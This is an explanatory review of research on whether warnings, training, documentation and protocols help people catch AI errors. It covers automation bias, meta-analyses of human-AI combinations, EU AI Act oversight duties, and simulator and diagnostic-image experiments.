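# Whether written guidance and protocols improve human judgement of AI outputs

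## What written guidance is meant to change, and how the change is measured

Organisations that use AI systems for work with serious consequences often have a person check the outputs. Written guidance is any text meant to change how that person judges them, such as a one-line warning on a screen, a rulebook, a description of the model or course material. Since the 1990s, researchers have tested such guidance in flight simulators, with physicians and with people who check facts.

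A doctor who looks at head CT scans for fresh bleeding is one such checker. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe the arrangement. An AI tool analyses the scan, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of haemorrhage. A radiologist or emergency clinician then reviews the flags, reads the images and decides under time pressure whether to intervene. A missed bleed delays treatment, and a false alarm can send a patient into a procedure for nothing. Before the doctor's first shift with the tool, the hospital might hand over texts like these:

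- A warning that the tool makes mistakes and that the doctor should check its output, perhaps with no word on which mistakes.
- A classification rule, which defines the categories of the task itself: how large and how bright a patch must be, for instance, to count as acute bleeding. Such a rule would be just as useful in a hospital with no AI.
- A checklist of things to do before signing off, such as looking again at the slices that the tool left unmarked.
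- Model documentation, which describes what the tool does, how accurate it is and where it fails (on blurred scans, say).
- Onboarding, a lesson before work starts on when to rely on this particular tool, possibly with practice scans and their correct answers.
- A protocol, which prescribes the order of steps. The doctor might have to write down a finding before the tool's marks appear.

A general warning gives the doctor a reason to be more suspicious but doesn't help them decide which flags to doubt. Model documentation and onboarding can help with that if they describe the tool's failures accurately and the doctor can recognise a matching case. A classification rule changes the doctor's own standard, so it can change the verdict on a scan whether the tool is right or wrong. Researchers often judge such rules by inter-rater agreement, which is how often different people give the same item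 the same label, usually corrected for chance. A protocol doesn't have to tell the doctor anything. Software can enforce it by withholding the tool's marks, so that nobody has to remember the instruction.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an effective overseer needs the power to affect the outcome, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control and fitting intentions. Written guidance mostly supplies knowledge. It does not help a doctor whose objections the hospital ignores, and it probably does little for someone whose attention drifts because the work is dull, such as the paper's example of a person supervising a fleet of self-driving vehicles. Sterz and colleagues also describe the evidence on training overseers as inconsistent.

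### Errors of reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated aid reports, or fails to report, instead of checking. Sterz and colleagues quote an older definition, in which people use the aid's result "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The bias can cause two kinds of error. A commission error is following an aid's wrong advice, as when the CT tool highlights a harmless calcification as a bleed and the doctor treats it as one. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not report it, as when the tool leaves a real bleed unmarked and the doctor does not find it.

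Over-reliance means accepting wrong AI advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct AI advice. Both are outcomes that an experimenter can count, whereas automation bias explains some of those outcomes. A doctor who studies a scan carefully and still agrees with a mistaken flag has over-relied, but not necessarily because of automation bias, since the case may just be hard. Sterz and colleagues mention too little trust in the system and too much confidence in one's own ability as explanations for under-reliance.

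Guidance on AI errors usually aims to reduce over-reliance. Some researchers doubt that it can do even this, and research on automated cockpits often claims that instructions cannot prevent automation bias. A reduction in over-reliance would not be enough to show that guidance improved people's judgement, because the same text may also have made them reject good advice.

### Experts and operators

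An expert practitioner is a person trained to make the judgement without AI, such as a radiologist or a forensic facial examiner. An operator runs or checks an AI-assisted process without specialist training in the judgement itself. Guidance would plausibly work differently for the two. A radiologist told to "check the output" can do so because she has another way to reach the answer. An operator given the same instruction may have no way of checking, and can only become more or less inclined to accept the output. Model documentation might then be more useful to the operator, who has little else to go on. The opposite is also possible, because an expert may be the only reader who can recognise the cases the documentation describes. An expert may also ignore the documentation out of confidence.

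Real jobs mix the roles of expert and operator. The emergency clinician in the CT example is a doctor trained to make many judgements without AI, but not a specialist in reading head scans. Gaube and colleagues divide oversight among an operator who monitors single outputs, a domain expert who reviews borderline cases, and developers who study the system's behaviour over time. In their hospital, a senior radiologist audits diagnoses while a clinical safety officer watches for drift, a gradual change in the tool's performance. The safety officer may not need to know how to read scans. "Expert" and "operator" therefore describe a person's relation to a particular judgement, and the same person can be an expert and an operator at different points in a shift.

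### What to compare with what

Suppose a hospital tests a written warning about an AI tool and reports that doctors who read it made the right call on 82% of scans. That figure can't show whether the warning worked. The doctors may have caught more of the tool's mistakes but also rejected more of its correct findings, and a single percentage combines the two effects. A useful report gives accuracy separately for cases where the AI's advice was right and cases where it was wrong. When there are only two possible answers, this is equivalent to reporting how often people accepted each kind of advice.

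Gaube and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of oversight. In error detection, people spot inadequate outputs and decide whether to override them. Oversight can also aim at what they call synergy, where people intervene on wrong outputs and leave right ones alone, so that person and AI together do better than either would separately. A study that shows people only the AI's mistakes can measure error detection but not synergy.

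Studies also need two baselines. The first is the accuracy of people working without the AI, which shows whether the AI contributes anything. It also helps prevent misreading of the acceptance figures, since a doctor who "accepts" an AI's correct flag of a bleed may have seen the bleed herself. Experimenters can separate agreement from influence by running a group without the AI, or by recording each person's answer before and after the advice appears. The second baseline is the accuracy of the AI alone, which is what someone would achieve by accepting every AI answer unchecked. This baseline is easy to omit because a study of human checking seems to be about the humans.

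The best evidence for including an AI-alone comparison comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments reported the performance of the person alone, the AI alone and the two together, and yielded 370 effect sizes. The paper reports these as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in units of standard deviation, corrected for small samples. On average, the combinations did clearly better than people working alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

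The average conceals a split. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI was better than the people, the combination fell short of the AI (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI of the same accuracy on different tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
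|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

On the hotel reviews, people working with the AI scored 14 points higher than unaided people but 4 points lower than the AI alone. The researchers hypothesise that people who are better at a task than the AI are also better at knowing when to trust their own judgement over its advice. If they are right, this matters for experts and operators, though what counts is their accuracy relative to the AI, not their professional training. A radiologist whose skill hasn't changed can go from being more accurate than the AI to less accurate when the hospital buys a better tool.

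The experiments match the checker's situation fairly well, because in more than 95% of the systems a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. However, the meta-analysis pooled studies of collaboration in general and did not isolate the effect of written guidance. Results varied enormously between experiments. Strong and weak AI systems were also compared across different studies, so other differences between those studies may explain part of the difference in results. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect from the type of participant, from explanations of the AI's answer or from a display of its confidence. They add that a gain over the unaided person can be the relevant measure where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. A hospital that may not let the CT tool decide alone has good reason to care about that gain, but it should still know whether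 the human step improves or worsens decisions compared with the tool alone.

The same team updated the work in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), this time covering only generative AI, with 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 effect sizes that included an AI-alone baseline, they again did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). In the new data, AI explanations were associated with larger gains over the unaided person, and crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, tended to gain less from AI than other participants did. Both findings are exploratory. AI agents did the search, screening and data extraction, and the team checked only 30 papers for each stage, so the exact figures should be treated with some caution. The similar pattern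 across two largely separate sets of studies is more persuasive than either effect size.

### When guidance produces a net gain

Guidance can make people less likely to accept wrong advice, as intended, and still lower their accuracy. In an invented example, a tool answers yes or no on 100 scans and is right on 80 of them. Without guidance, a doctor accepts 95% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones. Guidance on the tool's errors cuts acceptance of wrong answers to 40%, but also cuts acceptance of right answers to 88%. Because there are only two possible answers, the doctor is correct whenever they reject a wrong one, so their overall accuracy falls from 84% to 82.4%.

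| | Correct where the AI is right (80 scans) | Correct where the AI is wrong (20 scans) | Correct in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without guidance | 76 | 8 | 84 |
| With guidance | 70.4 | 12 | 82.4 |
| Accepting every answer | 80 | 0 | 80 |

The doctor catches four more of the tool's errors but discards 5.6 more of its correct answers, so total accuracy falls by 1.6 points even though over-reliance drops by a third.

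The general condition follows in a few steps. Let p be the AI's accuracy, a the share of right advice that the person accepts and b the share of wrong advice that the person accepts. The person's accuracy is then

pa + (1 − p)(1 − b).

The first term counts right advice that the person kept, and the second counts wrong advice that the person rejected. Now let guidance lower b by x and lower a by y. The second term grows by x(1 − p) and the first shrinks by yp. Guidance therefore produces a net gain only if

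x(1 − p) > yp.

In the example, the left side is 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04 and the right side is 0.07 × 0.80 = 0.056, so the condition fails.

The condition can be rearranged as y < x(1 − p)/p. If x is 20 points and the AI is right 80% of the time, acceptance of right advice must drop by less than 5 points. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the drop must be less than about 1 point, because there is less wrong advice to reject. A text that made doctors slightly more sceptical of all advice could therefore be worthwhile for an early version of a tool, but the same text could be harmful for a more accurate successor, because nearly every extra rejection would be of a correct answer.

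The better tool also changes how the doctor in the example compares with the AI alone. When the tool is 80% accurate, she beats it with or without the guidance. If it were 95% accurate and she accepted its right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, she would be right on 92.25% of scans without the guidance and 86.6% with it. Both are below the 95% she would get by accepting every answer. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern where the AI outperformed the human.

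The share of wrong advice in an experiment matters for the same reason. An experimenter who wants enough AI errors to analyse may make half of the advice wrong. With that mix, the guidance in the example would raise accuracy from 67.5% to 74%. But the guidance helps only when the AI's own accuracy is below about 74% (20 divided by 27), so correct results from a laboratory and a hospital could differ on whether the same text helps or harms. Reporting the separate acceptance rates also lets readers recompute the total for any value of p. This assumes that people do not change their habits as the AI's errors become rarer, which may well be false.

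The condition makes two simplifications. With more than two possible answers, a person who rejects wrong advice may choose another wrong answer. If they choose the right one only a fraction q of the time, the gain shrinks to qx(1 − p) and the condition becomes harder to meet. The condition also treats all errors as equally bad. If following wrong advice does harm K and rejecting right advice does harm k, guidance helps on balance when Kx(1 − p) > kyp. In the example, following wrong advice would have to be at least 1.4 times as harmful as rejecting right advice. Even this is too simple for a CT scan, because a doctor can miss a bleed by accepting the tool's wrong all-clear or by dismissing its correct warning. The harm comes from missed bleeds and false alarms, so a proper account would count those separately for right and wrong advice.

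### What European law expects

The EU's AI Act turns several kinds of guidance into legal duties. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, amended the Act and softened one of these duties. Article 4 used to require providers and deployers of AI systems (roughly, those who develop or market them and the organisations that use them) to ensure the AI literacy of their staff. It now requires them to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", taking into account the staff's knowledge, experience and training and the context of use. They need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The lawmakers said that a strict duty did not suit every organisation and that it burdened smaller companies. Deployers of high-risk systems still face more specific requirements on competence and training under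 Article 26(2), according to Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026).

Articles 13 and 14 apply to high-risk systems, and the Omnibus did not change their wording. RGPD's *Article 13 Transparency and provision of information to deployers* reproduces Article 13, which requires such systems to come with instructions for use that give deployers "concise, complete, correct and clear information". In the CT example the deployer would be the hospital, and a doctor might never see the instructions unless the hospital passed them on or built a lesson around them. The Act's term "operator" can mislead, because the definitions reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* apply it to providers, manufacturers, deployers, importers and the like, so the hospital itself is legally an operator.

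The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to supply the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override that output. Overseers must also be able "to remain aware" of the possible tendency to over-rely on the output, which the Article calls automation bias. The Article has no matching clause on under-reliance, although the duty to convey capacities as well as limitations could cover both. It also sets no test of whether people who know of this tendency accept fewer wrong outputs. For remote biometric identification, Article 14 prescribes a protocol under which a deployer may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Union or national law can lift this requirement as disproportionate in law enforcement,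 migration, border control and asylum.

Article 4 already applies, but the duties in Articles 13 and 14 do not yet. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives their new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, education and law enforcement, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A CT tool that counts as a high-risk medical device would fall under the later date. For AI in regulated products, the Omnibus also lets the Commission limit specific requirements, including those in Articles 13 and 14, where the product's own safety legislation already gives equivalent protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which requirements.

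## Flight and process-control simulators: being warned of failures and experiencing them

Under the AI Act, people who oversee a high-risk system are meant to remain aware of their tendency to over-rely on it. In the late 1990s, psychologists working with NASA tested a similar idea. They explained automation bias to some participants, told others only to check the automated aid, and counted how often each group made an error by following it. *Automation*, the psychologist Skitka's final report to NASA's Ames Research Center, describes this experiment and another in which people knew that the aid could fail but were told nothing about automation bias.

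### A fallible aid and accurate gauges

In both experiments, undergraduates used a simplified flight simulation on a desktop computer. Their main task was to use a joystick to keep a symbol for their own aircraft aligned with a moving circle. They also watched a map and pressed a red or blue button whenever the aircraft passed a marker of that colour. When a gauge elsewhere on the screen went into its red zone, they had to press its button, and when three did so at once, they had to press a reset button. If they didn't respond within ten seconds, the gauge returned to a safe value and they had missed the event.

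In Study 1, 80 students completed eight trials of a little over eight minutes each. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave six directives that the gauges or the map contradicted. The experimenters had warned the students that the aid could make both mistakes and told them that all the other instruments were always accurate, so the students knew to believe the gauges when the aid disagreed with them.

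They followed an average of 3.92 of the six false directives anyway. Almost a quarter followed all six, and only one person followed none. They also missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the same events.

Forgetting can't explain this, because every student with the aid later recalled that the gauges were accurate. On average, they also underestimated the aid, guessing that it had announced 81% of events and that 82% of its directives were right, when both figures were 94%. Students who thought it gave more wrong directives made fewer commission errors (a correlation of −0.44). Skitka's text describes the opposite relation, but the signs in her table support this reading. Commission errors correlated more strongly with the feeling that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map (0.66).

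Students still did better with the aid, responding correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for students without it. They gained about 11.2 events where the aid was correct, but lost 2.3 on unannounced events and 3.9 on false directives, which students without the aid did not receive. Simply obeying the aid would have produced 88 correct responses, so students with the aid did only slightly better than the aid alone, even though they also had perfectly accurate gauges.

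Study 1 shows that people can understand and remember a warning and still follow about two thirds of an aid's false directives. It can't show whether the warning reduced errors, because every student with the aid received it.

### Explaining automation bias

Study 2 varied the instructions. It had 144 students, of whom 48 worked alone and 96 in crews of two. In a crew, the pilot steered and pressed all the buttons, while the co-pilot helped to monitor the instruments and solved multiplication problems as a stand-in for other cockpit duties. All of them heard that the aid was reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges and map were always accurate. There were again six unannounced events and six false directives. The experimenters used three versions of the training:

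| Training | What participants heard about checking | False directives followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | They could check the aid's directives against the gauges and map | 3.84 |
| Must verify | They must check every directive | 3.31 |
| Automation bias | People tend to over-rely on aids; what omission and commission errors are and how to avoid them; they must check every directive | 2.59 |

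Half of the solo performers and crews also saw the word "Verify" on the screen with every directive.

Participants who had learned about automation bias followed 1.25 fewer false directives than those with the normal training, a drop of about a third, but they still followed 43% of them. Neither the on-screen prompt nor a second crew member made a detectable difference. Skitka had reasons to expect that a second person might or might not help, since two people have more chances to notice a problem but people also tend to make less effort in a group.

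The automation bias training included the order to check every directive, so the explanation's own effect is the advantage over the "must verify" training, which is only 0.72 directives. Skitka reports that the explanation group did significantly better than both of the others, but her standard deviations suggest that the smaller difference is less certain. If each version of the training went to 32 of the 96 solo performers and crews, the 1.25-directive advantage over the group told that they could check is about three standard errors, while the 0.72-directive advantage over the "must verify" group is about one and a half. The evidence is fairly good that an explanation plus an order to check worked better than telling people that they could check, but much weaker that the explanation added anything to the order.

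The training, the prompt and the second crew member did not significantly affect omission errors. Participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events on average. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka et al., 2000), the journal version of the experiment, reports the same split between the two kinds of error.

The results probably split this way because a false directive appears on the screen, which gives the participant something to check at that moment. An unannounced event gives no such signal, so the participant has to keep looking at the gauges throughout the flight while also steering. The automation bias training recommended this, but people had to remember it without a reminder on the screen. The "Verify" prompt couldn't have helped with unannounced events, because it appeared only when the aid had announced something.

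It is unclear whether the drop in commission errors was a net gain, because Skitka reports how people in Study 2 responded when the aid failed, but not whether the training also changed their responses to correct directives. The explanation cut acceptance of false directives by about 21 percentage points compared with the normal training. If 94% of the aid's directives were correct, as in Study 1, the training was a net gain only if acceptance of correct directives fell by less than about 1.3 points. The fall may well have been that small, because people could check a directive by glancing at the relevant gauge, and someone who looked would have no reason to reject a correct one. But looking takes time, and the gauge stayed in the red zone for only ten seconds.

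All of these figures come from students who had just learned the task. A parallel study at NASA Ames used pilots in a different simulator, and Skitka writes that automation bias remained a problem there too. Pilots have far more practice than undergraduates at reading instruments, but this did not make them immune. All the pilots worked in two-person crews, so the study can't show whether having a colleague reduced errors. Study 2 provides no evidence on whether explaining automation bias would help pilots as much as it helped students.

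### Missed alarms during training

Another way to make people careful is to let them see the aid fail. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) compared this with a warning alone. The researchers recruited 24 engineering students and excluded one who did not follow the instructions. The students supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system, which normally kept oxygen, pressure, temperature and other values within range by itself. Occasionally a valve leaked or a sensor failed, and an automated aid raised an alarm, named the fault and proposed a repair. The students could check the system for themselves, but each reading took a mouse click and disappeared after ten seconds, and they had two smaller tasks at the same time.

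The students spent a four-hour first session learning about the system and practising how to find and manage faults by hand. On another day they learned to use the aid. The experimenters told all of them that it could fail and warned them to cross-check. Ten faults occurred during this training. The aid handled all ten correctly for half of the students, but failed to raise an alarm on two for the other half. Students recorded the faults they noticed, and the experimenters gave feedback after each 20-minute unit so that nobody could overlook the missed alarms.

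A 100-minute test with 14 faults followed. The aid raised no alarm for the tenth and thirteenth faults and gave a false diagnosis of the fourteenth.

| | Warned only | Warned, and met missed alarms in training |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute before a fault, while the aid showed no problem | 14.43 | 19.06 |
| Failed to notice the first missed alarm | 80% | 18.2% |
| Failed to notice the second missed alarm | 22.2% | 18.2% |

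The figures for the first missed alarm correspond to eight of ten people and two of eleven. With groups this small, the true difference could be much smaller or larger than 62 points. Still, chance alone would not easily produce a difference this large, and the higher rate of checking beforehand makes it more believable.

By the second missed alarm, the difference had almost disappeared. The students who had only been warned had by then experienced a missed alarm in the test, and Bahner and colleagues credit that experience with the improvement. This is plausible, although no group got equally far into the test without a missed alarm. If they are right, people would learn the same lesson from a failure during real work as from one in training, and the purpose of the training would be to make the first failure happen where it does no harm.

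None of this carried over to the false diagnosis at the end. About 74% of the students followed it, with no difference between the groups. When checking the aid's earlier diagnoses, both groups had opened on average only 60% of the readings they needed. Students who later rejected the false diagnosis had opened 89% of the relevant readings, compared with 49% among those who followed it.

An earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper (2006), which Bahner and colleagues summarise, found the reverse pattern. The aid gave some participants false diagnoses during training, while a control group heard only that failures might occur. Participants who had met false diagnoses later verified diagnoses more thoroughly. They did not look at the system more often while the aid was silent, though this finding came from an exploratory analysis.

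Across the two experiments, people seem to have learned to distrust the function that had failed and not the aid as a whole. Bahner and colleagues contrast this with older research in which distrust spread from one function of a system to another. They think the narrower reaction is desirable because it lets people rely on a function that works while they check one that doesn't. But it also means that training would need to include failures of every main function, because a course that showed operators only missed alarms would leave them about as likely as before to accept a false diagnosis.

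The students who experienced missed alarms also received more information than the others. The general warning didn't include which failures to expect or how often, but students who saw the aid miss two faults in ten learned both. Students who received only the warning had seen the aid get all ten faults right, which may have undermined the warning. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of experiencing a failure from the effect of knowing specifically what goes wrong. Separating them would require a third group who read that the aid misses about two faults in ten before taking the same test.

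### An early false diagnosis

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, ran a larger experiment on false diagnoses, with 88 engineering students and a newer version of the spacecraft simulation. The experiment came from the same Berlin institute, so it is not an independent replication. All the students had practised finding faults by hand and passed a test of that skill. The experimenters told all of them that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and that they should always cross-check its diagnoses before confirming them.

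For half of the students, the aid's first diagnosis in the main session was false. It then gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before a final false one. The other half had the same run of correct diagnoses and the same final false one, but no early failure. Of the 44 students with no early failure, 9 (20.4%) followed the final false diagnosis, compared with 2 of the 44 (4.5%) who had experienced one. The difference is statistically significant but amounts to seven students.

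Reichenbach and colleagues started from a theory with two feedback loops. When an aid gives good advice, people trust it more and check it less. If checking less causes no problems, they check even less. A failure starts the opposite loop, in which people trust the aid less and check it more. The results support the predicted effect of failure better than the predicted gradual decline in checking. Among students who met no early failure, trust rose over the first 15 correct diagnoses, but checking did not decline significantly, and students were no more likely to accept the false diagnosis after 20 correct ones than after 5.

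The early failure had a lasting effect on how students checked the aid's diagnoses. In the longer sessions, students who had experienced it opened 97.4% of the readings needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92.0% for the others, and took no longer to decide. Their trust in the aid recovered after about 20 correct diagnoses, but their checking stayed nearly complete throughout, so a questionnaire about trust at the end of the session would have missed most of the benefit.

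Results differed more between the two spacecraft experiments than between the groups within the second. About 74% of the students in the 2008 experiment followed a false diagnosis, compared with 20.4% of those in the 2010 experiment who had not encountered one before, although all had received a warning to cross-check. The 2010 students had passed a test of manual fault-finding and opened far more of the relevant readings. Their skill may explain part of the gap, which would fit the idea that an instruction to check is more useful to people who can make the judgement themselves. However, the experiments also differed in other ways, including the details of the simulation and the failures that preceded the false diagnosis, so the comparison is only suggestive.

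In the 2008 experiment, about a fifth of the students who followed the false diagnosis had opened every reading that disproved it. They might have noticed the contradiction and believed the aid anyway, or they might not have taken in the readings. To find out which, Reichenbach and colleagues stopped the session as soon as a student had accepted or rejected the final diagnosis, and asked what the student had seen.

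Eleven students had accepted the false diagnosis. Six of them had not opened all the necessary readings. The other five had, but four of these could not correctly report what the readings showed. Three said the nitrogen flow was normal when it was much too low. Only one student knew about the contradictory evidence and followed the aid anyway, and he could not give a clear reason. Among the 77 students who had rejected the diagnosis, only four had similar gaps in their recall.

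The researchers call this a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect. It is a problem for any guidance that lists things to inspect, because people can complete every item without using the information, and a log of their mouse clicks would still show perfect compliance. Four people are enough to show that this happens, but too few to estimate how often.

### Can training or instructions prevent automation bias?

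Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed research on people who work with automated aids and concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". This conclusion needs some interpretation, because Manzey also co-authored the spacecraft experiments, in which training and early failures helped.

The experiments are consistent with the review if "prevented" means eliminated. After the most effective version of Skitka's training, students still followed 2.59 of six false directives on average. Two of the eleven students who had experienced missed alarms in training overlooked the first one in the test, and two of the 44 who had experienced a false diagnosis accepted the next one. But if the review's sentence means that training and instructions make no difference, it is wrong about commission errors in Skitka's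 experiment and about both kinds of failure in the Berlin experiments.

*Check the box!*, a later paper on AI in hiring, says that participants in the crew experiment who had learned about automation bias did better than the control group. This is true of commission errors, but the paper leaves out that there was no effect on omission errors. It also cites a flight-simulation study in which automation bias fell when people were responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. That result fits Skitka's first study, where errors correlated with people feeling that they had handed responsibility to the aid. It also suggests that an organisation may reduce automation bias more by changing what people are accountable for than by adding a sentence to their instructions.

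Parasuraman and Manzey explain both complacency and automation bias largely through attention. They find that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task. The simulators created this situation by having students hold a joystick steady or record a carbon dioxide level every minute. An instruction given before the session doesn't free attention during it. People who check one AI output at a time, with nothing else to do, might therefore benefit more from the same instruction than these students.

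The simulators were in one respect easier than much real work with AI, because the information needed to catch the aid's mistakes was always available. In the flight task, the gauges never failed. The experimenters had given the students an independent way to reach the right answer, which many operators lack. The students often failed to use this check, so having one is not enough. Parasuraman and Manzey also report automation bias among experts as well as novices.

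## A short warning about AI errors in a diagnostic classification task

The simulator students had to attend to other tasks at the same time. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, tested warnings on participants who judged one picture at a time, had no second task, and could see the right answer in the picture.

### The task

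Participants imagined that they were clinicians diagnosing an invented disease, Lindsay Syndrome, from images of tissue. Each image showed a mixture of dark pink and light yellow cells, and the majority colour decided the diagnosis. For each participant, the researchers randomly chose whether a dark or a light majority indicated the disease. The mixtures ranged from an obvious 80/20 to a closer 60/40. Everyone practised on 12 images first, and the researchers excluded anyone who twice failed to get five of the last six right.

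In the first phase, participants classified 60 images, each shown below a label from a simulated AI. The AI was right on 50 of them and wrong on all ten images of one near-even mixture, which in the first experiment was 40% dark and 60% light. None of these ten appeared among the first ten images, because an early error might have made people trust the AI less. In the second phase, participants learned that the AI was turned off and classified 25 more images alone. Five of these had the mixture that the AI had always got wrong, and another five were split exactly 50/50, so they had no right answer.

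In the first phase, errors on the AI's problem mixture show how often people followed wrong advice. In the second, they show whether people had adopted the AI's mistake. The same two researchers had found this kind of carry-over three years earlier in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, where people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after it stopped giving advice. "Bias" here means a systematic error, not prejudice.

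### "20% wrong" and "80% correct"

Experiment 1 had 175 university students. All of them read that the AI offered recommendations to help doctors. In addition, 64 read that 20% of its recommendations were wrong, 52 read that 80% were correct, and 59 read nothing about its accuracy. Both statements rounded the true error rate of 16.7%. The students made these errors on the AI's problem mixture:

| What students read about accuracy | With the AI (blocks 1 and 2) | After the AI was off (block 3) |
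|---|---|---|
| 20% wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 80% correct | 20% | 13% |
| Nothing | 29% | 19% |

Each block had five problem images, and students saw the AI's labels in blocks 1 and 2 but not in block 3. In the uninformed group, errors rose significantly from block 1 to block 2 and fell again in block 3. The other groups showed no significant change. The only significant difference between groups within any block was in block 2, where students who had read "20% wrong" made fewer errors than uninformed students (p = 0.022).

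This result is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. Emphasising the AI's errors and emphasising its accuracy did not lead to significantly different results in block 2 (p = 0.997), and no groups differed significantly in block 3, where an acquired bias would show. The abstract nevertheless says that emphasising errors did more than emphasising accuracy to stop people from following wrong advice and from acquiring the AI's bias.

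The "80% correct" group did not differ significantly from the uninformed group in block 2 either (p = 0.262). That p-value is strictly corrected for comparing every group in every block with every other, and the difference would have been significant without the correction. The data therefore fit at least as well with a simpler explanation, that any statement about accuracy makes people more careful. Vicente and Matute cite earlier experiments by Kim and Song in which people accepted fewer of an AI's suggestions when they knew its performance, and it made no difference whether they had read "20% error rate" or "80% accuracy". The three groups of students were in the predicted order in both phases, so a small framing effect may exist, but this experiment doesn't establish one.

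The numbers did not make students noticeably more likely to reject good advice. On the five mixtures where the AI was right, the "20% wrong" group made errors on about 1.6% of images and the uninformed group on about 1%. Across all 60 images, accuracy was about 96.5% in the "20% wrong" group and 94.3% in the uninformed group. Accepting every AI label would have given 83.3%.

### Knowing the error rate

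At the end of the session, the students estimated what percentage of the AI's recommendations had been wrong. The uninformed group had followed the AI's errors most, yet its average estimate of 22.3% was the closest to the true 16.7%. The average was 27.3% in the "20% wrong" group and 35% in the "80% correct" group.

An error rate, like a general warning, doesn't identify which labels are wrong. In this task, looking carefully at the image would show whether a label was wrong. The accuracy statements may have prompted students to look more carefully without improving any of their estimates.

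The second experiment supports the same conclusion. Participants who had read a general warning followed fewer wrong labels than those who had not, but among people who noticed errors, the two groups estimated similar error rates (24.4% and 20.5%). The students in Skitka's flight-simulator study also underestimated their aid's reliability, but still followed most of its false directives.

There are reasons not to make too much of the contrast, though. The students gave their estimates after the unassisted phase, so some may have realised only then that the AI had been misleading them. The averages also hide large differences between students. In the uninformed group, errors on the problem mixture averaged 29% with a standard deviation of 37 points, so many students made few or none of these errors while others followed the AI most of the time. The students who gave good estimates may not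 have been the ones who followed the AI, since somebody who believes a wrong label wouldn't count it as an error.

### A general warning, tried twice

Experiment 2 replaced the percentages with a general statement. All 198 participants, recruited online, read that diagnostic AI can help to reduce human error. About half also read that AI systems "are not infallible", can be biased and can make wrong recommendations, while the comparison group read only the favourable statement. The experiment therefore tests the realistic case of a warning that follows praise, but it does not compare the warning with no text at all.

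Experiment 3 repeated this with 243 new participants and added a group of 78 who never received any AI advice. This group had also read the warning. In both experiments the AI's problem mixture was now 60% dark and 40% light. Participants made these errors on it:

| Group | While the AI gave advice | After the AI was off |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2, warning | 17% | 14% |
| Experiment 2, no warning | 30% | 28% |
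| Experiment 3, warning | 32% | 15% |
| Experiment 3, no warning | 35% | 24% |
| Experiment 3, no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

In Experiment 2 the warning clearly helped (p = 0.005 across both phases), and the people who read it were no worse at classifying the mixtures the AI got right. In Experiment 3 the same warning made almost no difference while the AI was giving advice.

The AI still caused many errors among people who had read the warning. They misclassified 32% of the problem images when working with the AI, compared with 4% for people who had read the warning and worked alone. The AI did help on images with 40% dark cells, which it labelled correctly. On these, unassisted participants made errors 13% of the time and warned participants with the AI only 5%. But over all 60 images, warned participants with the AI made about twice as many errors as people without it (6.3% against 3.2%).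 In the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, people who were better than the AI usually gained from working with it. Here, people made so few errors alone that the AI could prevent only a few and could cause many more.

Vicente and Matute seem right to conclude that the warning had a limited effect while the AI was assisting people and that stronger interventions may be necessary. They separately claim that the third experiment replicated the warning's protective effect on people's later, independent decisions.

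### What stayed after the AI was off

People who had never seen the AI's labels had an error rate of 6%. In the unassisted phase of Experiment 3, the error rate was about 18 percentage points above this baseline for unwarned participants and about 9 points above it for warned participants. The warning may therefore have halved the extra error carried over from the assisted phase, although it had barely changed how often people followed the AI during that phase.

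The researchers argue for this effect by noting that, after the AI was off, the unwarned group still differed significantly from the unassisted group (p = 0.001), whereas the warned group did not (p = 0.485). This doesn't test the warning's effect, because the warned and unwarned groups may still not differ significantly from each other, and when compared directly they did not. The gap of 9 points is about two standard errors, which is borderline even before correcting for multiple comparisons.

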